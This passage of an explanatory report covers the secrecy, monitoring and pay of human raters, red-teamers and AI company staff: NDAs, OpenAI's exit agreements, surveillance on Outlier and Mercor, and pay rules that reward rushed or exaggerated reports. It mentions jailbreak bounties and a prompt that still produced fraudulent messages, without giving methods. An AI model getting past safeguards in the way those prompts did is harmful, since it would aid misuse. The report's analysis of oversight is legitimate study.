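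Both Sama workers eventually received their contracts and NDAs, which the company had not given them at hiring. One NDA arrived without its second page, which contained clauses 4 to 11 of 17, and Sama supplied the page only after another request. Teleperformance gave one worker a contract, another an appointment letter and the third neither. It gave none of them an NDA.

Sama's document is labelled a "mutual" agreement. Clause 1 defines confidential information to include employee information and anything related to the company's operations. Tighanimine and colleagues read this as covering a worker's own hours, tasks and performance standards. Under clause 6, the duty of secrecy lasts for five years after the worker leaves. Under clause 7, the company can claim money from a worker and ask a court to order her to stop disclosing confidential information.

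A sample of five people is too small to show how common such clauses are, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. Several of the researchers belong to the African Content Moderators Union, and the workers, who took part as co-researchers, had already spoken publicly about their jobs. But the clauses come from the company's documents, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or sympathies. A court might not read clause 1 as broadly as the researchers do.

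Not having a copy of an NDA may matter as much as the clauses in it. The rule for truthful reporting depends on the loss a worker expects. Without a copy, she has to guess what her NDA forbids, and the safest guess is that it forbids everything. That could be why some workers say nothing even to a therapist.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees of AI companies usually know more about the models than raters do, and they can have far more money at stake. In May 2024, the news site Vox published the terms of an agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. According to Vox, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed.

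Anyone who refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, or broke its terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, according to Futurism. This was a stake in the company that they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) adds that the wording had been standard since 2019 and that some people had seven days to sign. OpenAI resisted when at least two of them asked for more time, and told one that not signing "could impact your equity".

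OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms. Vox then published a document from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for employees' equity. According to Vox, the document gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it. Altman may have signed it without reading those passages, but his signature made it harder to excuse his not knowing about them.

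On 23 May, OpenAI reversed the policy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork and to release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

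Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could have kept people quiet. For a former safety reviewer with $2 million in vested equity, even a 5 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100,000. The ban on mentioning the agreement could also mislead outsiders. If ten people leave a safety team and none of them criticises the company, an outsider may conclude that they had no complaints. An outsider who knew that all ten had signed the agreement could infer very little from their silence.

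The reversal dealt with criticism and equity, but NDAs still barred former employees from revealing confidential information. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies raised this problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and all four who were still there signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They argued that whistleblower laws did not protect them enough because these laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

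The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let employees raise such concerns publicly too, provided trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

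A company could accept the first principle with little risk to its secrets. The last principle is harder to accept, because the employee and the company may well disagree about whether the other processes have failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

The complaint to the SEC was more serious than the dispute over criticism because it accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers told the agency that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized employees who took concerns to federal regulators, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). They also alleged that employees had to waive their right to federal whistleblower payments, as VCPost's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC to Investigate 'Restrictive'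 NDAs* (2024) reports. Neither OpenAI nor the SEC immediately responded to ABC News' questions.

In August, US senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive wording. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had approved those requests (Grassley, 2024). An employee who has to ask her company before contacting a regulator identifies herself as the source by asking, so such a rule would defeat any promise of anonymity.

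### What staff and red-teamers may say now

The contracts that AI companies' employees sign are mostly private, so outsiders can't easily check whether companies have kept promises like OpenAI's. In *Call on AI companies*, a coalition of whistleblowing organisations, scholars and AI groups asks the companies to publish at least their whistleblowing policies. NDAs remain routine for raters. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that workers often have to sign one when they accept a task.

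More is public about the terms for outside red-teamers. When OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, it told them they would work under an NDA and projects might stay confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their own research, and OpenAI said it had published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts. This arrangement lets the company decide which findings the public sees and when, even if the contract gives it no formal right to approve an evaluator's report.

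OpenAI's recent terms for testing safeguards against biological misuse are more explicit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offers a reward for a single prompt that gets the model to answer five dangerous questions about biology. The NDA covers the tester's prompts, the model's answers, all findings and all communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, again with an NDA, and set no date after which testers could publish. The terms appear to cover reassuring results too, so a tester who tried and failed to break the safeguards couldn't publish that either.

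Red-teamers have sometimes spoken out anyway. After GPT-4's release, the Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the model's red-teamers, who shared concerns about how quickly language models were advancing.

Another GPT-4 tester got into trouble for speaking before the release. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan describes joining a red team of about 30 people in 2022, when the model was still secret. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch but that the company was nowhere near having the model under control. He asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, and the staff wouldn't say. Friends in AI safety research suggested he approach OpenAI's board, and he spoke to a member who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but never used it.

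Another red-teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Nathan from the project for talking to people outside it. The board member then told him that she had heard he was indiscreet and that she would pursue the matter internally. This is only one side's account, and most companies would object to a tester discussing an unreleased product with friends. But he was also trying to warn a member of the company's own board. He later wrote that he kept quiet for so long partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI, a motive that would exist even without a contract.

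### Whether NDAs make feedback worse

Some critics argue that NDAs harm AI systems as well as workers. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, objects to restrictive NDAs and argues that safer, better systems depend on treating data workers as skilled people. The argument rests on the premises that workers under NDAs can't discuss their work with each other, don't know what their labels are for, and can't report faults outside the company.

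Comparing notes matters because instructions are never complete. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer concise answers, one rater might take "concise" to mean short and another to mean without repetition. If they talk, they will probably notice the difference and can ask the vendor. Otherwise both keep guessing, and most raters may guess wrong in the same way.

Dias quotes terms from the vendor Appen that prohibit workers from discussing confidential information in outside groups or chats. But she found some of her sources through groups where workers help each other with instructions, so the rule doesn't stop everyone.

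Some restrictions on what raters can discuss also improve labels, because they keep raters' judgements independent. If nine raters judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but if eight of them copy the ninth, that falls to 70 per cent. A vendor could let raters discuss the guidelines but not their answers to current tasks.

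There is strong evidence that raters often don't know what their labels are for. Besides the Remotasks workers in Kenya, Dias describes gig workers in Africa who unknowingly helped the US military through Appen. Not knowing the purpose could plausibly make labels worse. For example, a rater can better judge whether a medical answer is clear enough if she knows whether nurses or patients will read it.

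Workers lack information about their projects mostly because clients and vendors don't tell them, not because of NDAs. An NDA forbids people to pass on what they know, and clients and vendors could withhold the same information from workers who had signed nothing. An NDA might even help workers learn more, since a client has less to fear from explaining a project to people who have promised not to repeat it.

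The contracts themselves are direct evidence that NDAs restrict reports to outsiders. Suppose a rater notices that a model keeps giving the wrong dose of a common drug, but her form has no space for this and her supervisor doesn't pass it on. An NDA may stop her from telling a pharmacists' association or a journalist, who could press the company to fix it. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), a Kenyan labeller says that the only way to raise a dispute was to talk to the supervisor, and that this hadn't worked. The labeller was describing problems at work rather than faults in a model, though both might well go to the same supervisor.

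Even if all three premises were true, people might still be candid with the company itself. A rater under an NDA can still mark answer B as better, and a safety reviewer can still tell her manager that a model is dangerous. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its signatories could raise concerns with their companies. Nathan says he told OpenAI exactly what he thought. Secrecy may even make internal reports more candid, as it did with the private ratings Filippas and colleagues studied. A red-teamer may write more bluntly if she knows her report won't end up in a newspaper and embarrass people she likes.

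This reply works best for people who know what they signed. A worker who thinks she can't talk to her therapist may also hesitate to send her vendor a written complaint. A manager who knows that a reviewer can't take her finding elsewhere has less reason to act on it, and the reviewer may stop writing reports after a few are ignored. Both effects are plausible, but neither Equidem nor Tighanimine and colleagues compared what people with and without NDAs told their employers. The evidence that NDAs limit what outsiders learn is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they distort oversight signals.

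Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could learn a lot about a company's plans from its rating guidelines, which is reportedly why Google left Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it. Katya, the former content marketer, read conversations between a chatbot and real users, who would probably not want her to repeat them. Publishing a prompt that gets a model to help with biological weapons is dangerous until the company fixes the fault, and perhaps afterwards if the prompt also works on other models. Fixes can take a long time. More than a year after his tests, Nathan wrote that one of his prompts for producing fraudulent messages had worked on every version of GPT-4 before the newest.

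These reasons support narrower contracts than the ones Sama's workers signed. Protecting users' privacy doesn't require a worker to hide her own hours or performance targets. A red-teamer who can't safely publish a dangerous prompt could still say that the safeguards failed, how long she took to defeat them and whether the company responded. This would tell attackers that the safeguards can be beaten, so a company could reasonably ask her to wait a few months while it tries to fix them.

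## Monitoring of people while they work

Vendors collect information about the workers who rate AI answers, and some now record raters' screens as they work. Vendors describe this as protection against fraud. Critics worry that it also makes raters less candid, because people who know they are being watched may avoid any answer that could get them into trouble.

### Checking the work, the answer and the person

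Process monitoring records how a person works, for example by logging keystrokes, taking screenshots or timing each task. Output checking tests the person's answers, often with gold questions, for which the vendor already has accepted answers. An identity check tests whether the person using an account is the one who registered it, usually by comparing their face with the photo on an official document.

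Suppose most raters prefer answer A to answer B, but four raters choose B.

| Rater | What she did | Output check | Process monitoring | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Read both answers and preferred B | Disagrees with most raters | Four minutes of reading | Passes |
| Bea | Clicked on B without reading | Disagrees with most raters | Three seconds | Passes |
| Chloe | Asked a chatbot on her phone and copied its choice | Disagrees with most raters | Two quiet minutes | Passes |
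| Dina | Read both and preferred A, but thought the vendor wanted B | Disagrees with most raters | Four minutes of reading | Passes |

Only Dina misreported what she believed, and the records don't distinguish her from Ana. Process monitoring exposes Bea, who made no effort. It would also have exposed Chloe if she had opened the chatbot on her work computer. An identity check would catch a fifth rater working on her cousin's account, though she might be honest about which answer she preferred.

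Process monitoring could also help an honest rater. A vendor that looks only at answers may drop both Ana and Bea for disagreeing with the majority, but a record of Ana reading for four minutes is a reason to keep her.

### The complaints against Outlier

Scale AI owns Outlier, a platform that pays freelancers to write prompts, rank chatbots' answers and correct mistakes. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the Vienna privacy group noyb announced that it had filed five complaints against Scale AI on 27 October. It said Outlier has more than 900,000 workers. The complaints rely on the GDPR, which also helped moderators in Kenya and Nigeria get copies of their contracts.

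According to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, France, Italy and the Netherlands received one complaint each and Austria received two. Each complaint concerns one worker, and all five object to trackers on workers' devices, repeated biometric checks, and unanswered requests from workers for their own data. Scale AI has no main establishment in the European Union, so no single regulator takes the lead.

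Much of the evidence comes from DiPLab, a research group that studies digital platform labour, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis for unions. They published their report, *Surveillance at scale*, on 15 October. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and watched"; Carrer, 2026) reports that the researchers interviewed 35 workers and identified 16 software tools that Outlier used to monitor them. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Reuters counted as many as 19 trackers in the complaints.

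The most detailed allegation about recording concerns Fullstory, a tool that website owners use to study visitors' behaviour. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input and made network requests every few seconds, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. A replay like that might show that a rater who chose B had first chosen A and then gone back to the guidelines, which her final label would not show.

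*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the complaints also describe trackers linked to TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and other companies, which allegedly received IP addresses, identifiers and details of the pages workers visited. A recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May, made for the Dutch complaint, showed connections to seven outside services, including LinkedIn and Google. Carrer adds that, according to the researchers, some data also went to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

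If that is right, it could make raters less pseudonymous to AI companies. A company that knows a rater only as worker 4471 might learn more about her from her IP address or device. Meta is a customer and part-owner of Scale AI, so a Facebook tracker on the work site could in principle send Meta information about its own raters. It is unknown whether any client has used such data to judge raters.

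Ghostery's *outlier.ai*, a public count of trackers on the site, offers some independent support. Ghostery observed 32 trackers over many visits. Fullstory and Facebook were each on about 51 per cent of the pages, and TikTok was on 47 per cent. But the count doesn't separate pages where people work from pages that advertise jobs, where marketing trackers are routine.

Workers must also submit identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. According to the complaints, Outlier repeated these checks without explanation. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb alleges that none received an answer.

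The researchers intended from the start to support lawsuits. Le Bonniec and Casilli's *AI Workers' rights litigation* describes a project by DiPLab, Reversing.Works and the French legal group Intérêt à Agir with three steps: interviews, a technical analysis, and legal actions across the European Union. The paper doesn't name the platform, but the same three groups supported noyb's complaints. Their purpose is a bigger concern for the interviews than for the technical findings, because people with grievances may have been more willing to talk, whereas another engineer could check the technical findings by recording the network traffic again.

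### Scale AI's reply and its own monitoring rules

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. According to the company, the tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and ensure accurate payment. It also said that it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

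Scale AI's reply mentioned a separate screen-recording tool, which contributors switch on themselves for some projects. Popular AI reports that, under a company notice dated 19 August 2026, this tool can take a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes record video. The screenshots can include other tabs, notifications and personal material. Scale AI deletes most of them after seven days but can keep videos for 90. It states that the tool doesn't record webcam footage, sound or keystrokes that aren't visible on the screen. This statement doesn't contradict the allegation about Fullstory, which is a different tool.

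One screenshot a minute is enough to catch repeated cheating on the same computer, but it can't catch a rater who uses a chatbot on her phone. If she opens a chatbot on the computer for 20 seconds, the software has about a one-in-three chance of capturing it. If she does this ten times, the chance of at least one capture rises to 98 per cent.

Scale AI can suspend an account or withhold payment based on automated detections, sometimes after a single image. A rater might reasonably worry that the software will misread an innocent tab, such as a medical website she opened to check an answer.

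Scale AI also states in the notice that it does not rely on consent as its legal basis for screen monitoring under the GDPR, which complicates its claim about consent. It relies on "legitimate interests", which requires a company to weigh its needs against workers' rights. A worker may refuse to let the tool record her, but then she can't do paid work on a project that requires it. She keeps her account and can still take unmonitored projects, if any are available.

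The regulators had made no finding against Scale AI by 3 November 2026. noyb wants them to impose fines and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Task assignment may affect raters' candor more than the advertising trackers do. Carrer reports that an automated system assigns tasks using data on workers' performance and behaviour. If so, a rater could lose work because of how she behaved on screen without learning the reason.

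### Mercor's required software

Dzieza reported in The Verge and New York Magazine that Mercor, the vendor that hired the former content marketer Katya, uses monitoring software called Insightful to manage more than 30,000 workers. Mercor tells contractors in its rules that it looks for tampering with "Insightful or other required software". It also reviews work for impersonation, shared accounts and "the misuse of LLMs and other AI tools".

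Another item on Mercor's list is work that doesn't reflect "genuine effort or reasoning". Software can record some signs of effort, such as how long a document stayed open, but reasoning is much harder to detect. For example, a doctor who immediately recognises a dangerous dose may leave a shorter record than a layperson who reads the answer three times and misses it.

Insightful says in its marketing material that its client Mercor adopted the software after seeing fraud among its contractors. Insightful sells the software, so it has an interest in presenting fraud as the problem, but Mercor's own rules suggest that Mercor worries about fraud too.

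Monitoring also creates records that can leak. Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that at least seven class-action lawsuits were filed against Mercor in the weeks after a data breach at another company. The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. A screenshot might include a critical comment that a rater meant only for her project manager. Even if Mercor kept its promises of confidentiality, it could fail to protect her if the screenshot were stolen.

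Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace monitoring platforms and found that all nine sent identifying details about workers, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies. The recipients included Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

### Accounts for sale

Vendors do have a fraud problem. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier pays more in richer countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through a Canadian or Spanish account.

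In one experiment, a reporter posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in his name, using an internet connection that would appear to come from a Spanish home. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of his identity document. He then tried to buy an account from another dealer for $70. The dealer demanded and received $30 more, then asked for another $50 without handing over an account.

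In a second experiment, a reporter advertised for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40 per cent of its earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the offer with him. One said that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him half. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had detected them.

Black-market dealers aren't reliable witnesses, and at least one of these dealers was a swindler, though some workers showed the reporters images of accounts they claimed to have used. The investigation is good evidence that people trade in accounts, but it can't show what share of Outlier's labels comes from traded accounts. Outlier didn't answer the reporters' questions directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud.

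Those signals are a form of process monitoring, and they are useful because an identity check establishes only who opened an account. If the owner later gives someone else the password, only another check or an unusual pattern of work is likely to reveal the change.

Account trading can damage feedback even when raters give their honest opinions. Suppose a company wants to know how Canadians react to a chatbot's jokes about politicians. A Kenyan rater working through a Canadian account may report exactly what she thinks, but the company will record her opinion as a Canadian's. If this happens often, it will bias the results in a consistent direction.

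A borrowed account also hides the rater's identity from the vendor, but it doesn't make her free to speak, because the account's owner can replace her at any time. Reporting a fault in the guidelines could also draw attention to the account.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives a widely cited early estimate of how often paid online workers use a chatbot to do their tasks. The researchers hired 44 people on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to shorten summaries of medical research. They used a classifier to find text that resembled ChatGPT's, and keystroke records to check whether people had typed or pasted their answers. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

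The sample was small, and summarising is a task that chatbots do quickly. In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues gave a summarising task to workers on Prolific. They estimated chatbot use at about 30 per cent when workers received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, such as by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. A vendor could try both measures before it starts taking screenshots.

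Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, provide a newer estimate based on self-reports. Of the participants they surveyed on an online research platform, 34 per cent reported using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The true share may be higher, since some people probably denied it. Neither estimate covers professional raters comparing two answers. A chatbot would save these raters much more effort when a project demands a long written justification than when they only have to click on the better answer.

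Chatbot use matters because it hides the source of a judgment. If a rater pastes in both answers and copies the chatbot's choice, the AI company pays for a human's judgment but receives the chatbot's. The label may be correct, but if many raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries written with language models were of high quality but unusually similar. They also found that people told not to use a chatbot left out more of the essential information.

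### Research on monitored workers

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined research on monitoring in other jobs, covering 94 samples and 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but it increased stress whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively.

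An earlier meta-analysis of 70 samples, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), found small average effects. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11, so monitoring accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between people. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance, and its correlation with counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately breaking rules, was 0.09. These averages can hide large effects in particular workplaces, but they don't suggest that monitoring usually changes people's behaviour much.

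In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored ones reported more misconduct, such as unapproved breaks and deliberately slow work. That could be because employers monitor the people they already distrust, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave tasks to about 200 other employees, told half that they would be under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who expected surveillance cheated more.

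Thiel and colleagues argue that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, as if the watcher were now responsible for it. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly. Cheating on a task resembles dishonest rating more than stress does, but people who cheat want a reward they haven't earned, while Dina gave a false answer because she thought the vendor wanted it.

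In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Falk and Kosfeld tested how people respond to an employer who restricts them. A participant playing a worker received 120 points and decided how many to give to a partner playing the employer, who received two points for each one she gave. Before she decided, the employer could set a minimum gift or let her choose freely. The researchers varied the size of that minimum between groups.

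| Minimum the employer could impose | Average gift when left free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 18 |
| 20 points | 17 | 25 |

Setting a minimum of 5 points cut the average gift by half, even though it should have affected only the people who wanted to give less than that. Many participants took the minimum as a sign of distrust and stopped being generous. The highest minimum, 20 points, still benefited employers because it forced the least generous people to give that much.

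Later results were weaker. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants, using the two lower minimums. They again found that control made some people less generous, but usually not by enough to leave the employer clearly worse off.

Nobody watched the workers in these experiments, so the experiments are evidence about control in general, not monitoring specifically. They may still be relevant to the parts of a rater's job that nobody can force her to do well. A vendor can require her to choose response A or B, but it can't require her to notice that a guideline is dangerous and explain why in an optional comment box. A rater who feels distrusted might choose a response and leave the box empty.

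### Whether monitoring makes ratings less candid

The argument that monitoring reduces candor has three premises: workers know they are being watched, they expect punishment for unusual answers or slow work, and they change their answers as a result.

Many workers know they are being monitored. Outlier's contributors start the screen recorder themselves, and Mercor names Insightful in its rules. But noyb's complaints also concern trackers that workers may never have noticed, and a rater can't adjust her answers to a tracker she doesn't know about. Hidden tracking may violate privacy more seriously but affect candor less, at least until workers find out about it.

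Evidence that workers expect punishment is stronger for slowness than for unusual opinions. For *Digital Surveillance* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a US government watchdog, reviewed 122 studies and interviewed people from 11 organisations. Several interviewees warned that monitoring tools miss time spent reading or thinking, so careful people look unproductive. Workers on Outlier told researchers that they lost half their pay if they exceeded a task's time limit.

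A vendor can tell from the label alone whether an opinion is unusual, so screenshots add little information about that. Scale AI presents its recording tool as a way to prevent fraud and pay people accurately, and a source quoted by Eastern Eye also said that such systems exist to ensure accurate payment. Even so, a worker who loses her account without an explanation may not know whether the cause was an open tab, a slow hour or a run of unpopular labels, so she may avoid all three.

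Monitoring can also make labels less accurate without making raters less candid. Suppose a rater earns $5 for comparing two answers about a medicine. She suspects that the more confident answer is wrong, and could check in six minutes on a medical website. But she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the software will flag the visit, which would cost her $400 in future work. That is an expected loss of $20, so she doesn't look. She chooses the more confident answer because, from what she knows, it still seems slightly better.

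The remaining premise, that workers change their answers, has the least evidence. In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) analysed 200 Reddit posts and interviewed ten people to study how workers respond to monitoring. Some workers misled the software or deliberately slowed down, and one post described people sacrificing quality to improve their times. The researchers chose posts with many comments and excluded forums devoted to a single company, including one for Mechanical Turk workers. Their study shows some of the ways people resist monitoring, but not how common these are among raters.

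Sum and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that come closer. In one, London bus drivers changed how they drove to avoid alerts from a monitoring system. In the other, teachers used software to monitor their pupils while supervisors and parents monitored the teachers, who chose which data to highlight and which to leave out. The teachers acted much like a safety reviewer who omits a failed test because her manager will judge her by the report. This is only an analogy, because the teachers weren't judging an AI model.

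Gnambs and Kaspar cite a survey experiment in which people changed their answers merely because they believed a human was observing them. The parallel with rating AI answers is limited, because such surveys ask about embarrassing behaviour and a rater has little reason to be embarrassed about preferring one answer to another.

Monitoring probably affects the candor of safety reviewers more than that of raters, because the vendor can identify raters anyway, while a reviewer might otherwise report anonymously. If her company takes screenshots of her laptop, they may show a harsh draft that she later softened, or the anonymous form as she fills it in. She could use her own device, but many of the documents she needs may exist only on the company's.

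Most studies of monitoring measure performance, stress, attitudes or misconduct. None of the experiments above compared what people believed about an AI system's answers with what they reported. A vendor could run such an experiment by randomly assigning raters to recorded and unrecorded versions of the same project, with identical tasks, pay and deadlines. An outside researcher would then ask each rater in confidence whether she had submitted any label she didn't believe.

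If 20 per cent of unrecorded raters and 25 per cent of recorded ones said yes, the researcher would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The coin method would protect raters who didn't trust the researcher, but it would require about 6,000 people in each group. Mercor's workforce is large enough for either version.

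## Time limits, piece pay and payment for success

Vendors also use time records to calculate a rater's pay. Some Outlier workers say that on certain projects the company pays nothing for a task they haven't finished when the time runs out. A rule like this costs a careful rater money even if nobody at the vendor cares which answer she prefers.

### Four ways to pay for a judgment

A rater on hourly pay earns a fixed amount for each hour she works, while one on piece pay earns a fixed amount for each task she finishes. With capped time, the vendor pays for her minutes up to a limit for each task. With payment for success, she earns money only if her work produces a particular result, such as getting a model to break its safety rules.

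Suppose a rater needs ten minutes to compare two answers properly. She could also do it badly in five minutes, or click on one of them at random after one. If tasks never run out, she earns these amounts per hour:

| Pay scheme | Ten minutes per task | Five minutes per task | One minute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 an hour | $14 | $14 | $14 |
| $1.17 a task | $7 | $14 | $70 |
| $14 an hour, capped at five minutes a task | $7 | $14 | $14 |

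Hourly pay gives a rater no reason to rush, but it also pays her for time she spends idle. Under piece pay, the faster she works, the more she earns per hour, with no upper limit. If her paid time is capped at five minutes per task, she earns nothing extra by finishing in one minute, but any time she spends after the fifth minute is unpaid. If the vendor credits her with the full five minutes however quickly she finishes, the cap becomes piece pay.

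The schemes in the table mainly affect a rater's effort, because none of them depends on which answer she picks. Payment for success does depend on her answer, so it can also reward her for giving one she doesn't believe.

### A survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, presents a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available.

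Only 14 per cent thought their employer had made it completely clear which metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing. Half called the metrics somewhat unclear and 36 per cent very unclear. The survey reports that 31 per cent had been suspended, though the same sentence also gives the figure as "nearly a quarter". Of those suspended, 88 per cent were not paid during the suspension. A rater who doesn't know how the vendor judges her may concentrate on speed, because the timer is the only measure she can see.

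About 69 per cent of respondents had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of this group said the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60 per cent skipped tasks or passed them to someone else for this reason at least occasionally.

The union posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to see and answer it. The union was also campaigning for better pay at one of the vendors. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how common these problems are among US raters in general. The interviews are more useful as evidence of how particular pay rules work.

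One interviewee, who worked for the vendor TELUS Digital checking whether YouTube videos broke the platform's rules, reported being paid for only five minutes when a video with a five-minute allowance took ten. Other TELUS workers reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, a rater who spends the ten minutes such a video needs earns $7 an hour.

The interviewee added that a video could last three hours. Suppose it contains one brief violation, equally likely to come at any point. A rater who watches only the first five minutes at normal speed has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. Nearly all her mistakes will be approvals of bad videos, so hiring more raters who also watch only the beginning won't help much. She could honestly mark the video as unfinished, but if the form offers only "acceptable" and "not acceptable", she has to imply that she checked something she didn't.

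A rater loses less by spending the extra five minutes when no other task is waiting, since she gives up only free time, unless the vendor penalizes her for a slow average. A worker at Digitive, another contractor, recalled a manager telling raters to "get your times down" or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI through the vendor GlobalLogic, said raters were told to ask Google's chatbot Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour researching it themselves. A rater who does this may judge a Google model's answer using output from another Google model, or even from the same one.

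AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports similar accounts from more than 50 interviews with workers for Outlier and its competitors. John, a British worker on $15 an hour, spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25. On some Outlier projects, workers who passed the time limit could continue at a lower rate, but received nothing if they didn't finish within the extra time. A teacher in the United States spent two hours reworking a document after the system flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't identify the other, and faced losing the whole payment. A worker in that position has a reason to write whatever the automated check will accept. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

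Some professionals earn far more. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more for expert AI trainers. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Time caps are still a problem at these rates. At $150 an hour, five unpaid minutes cost an expert $12.50, and she has more to lose if the vendor drops her for being slow.

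### Paying a red-teamer only when the model fails

A former Outlier worker told the survey's interviewers about "adversarial probing", a form of red-teaming. Workers had two hours to get a model to break, and they earned nothing if it didn't.

Suppose such a task pays $60, and a red-teamer who searches honestly has a 40 per cent chance of finding a real failure in time. Her expected pay is $24. She could instead take a borderline answer, perhaps a vague remark about picking locks, and report it as a serious failure. If nobody checks, she gets $60. If someone does, she loses the payment and $100 in future work. With c as the chance of a check, the exaggerated report is worth:

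(1 − c) × $60 − c × $100 = $60 − $160 × c

| Chance of a check | Expected pay for exaggerating | What pays better at the start | What pays better after two hours without a failure |
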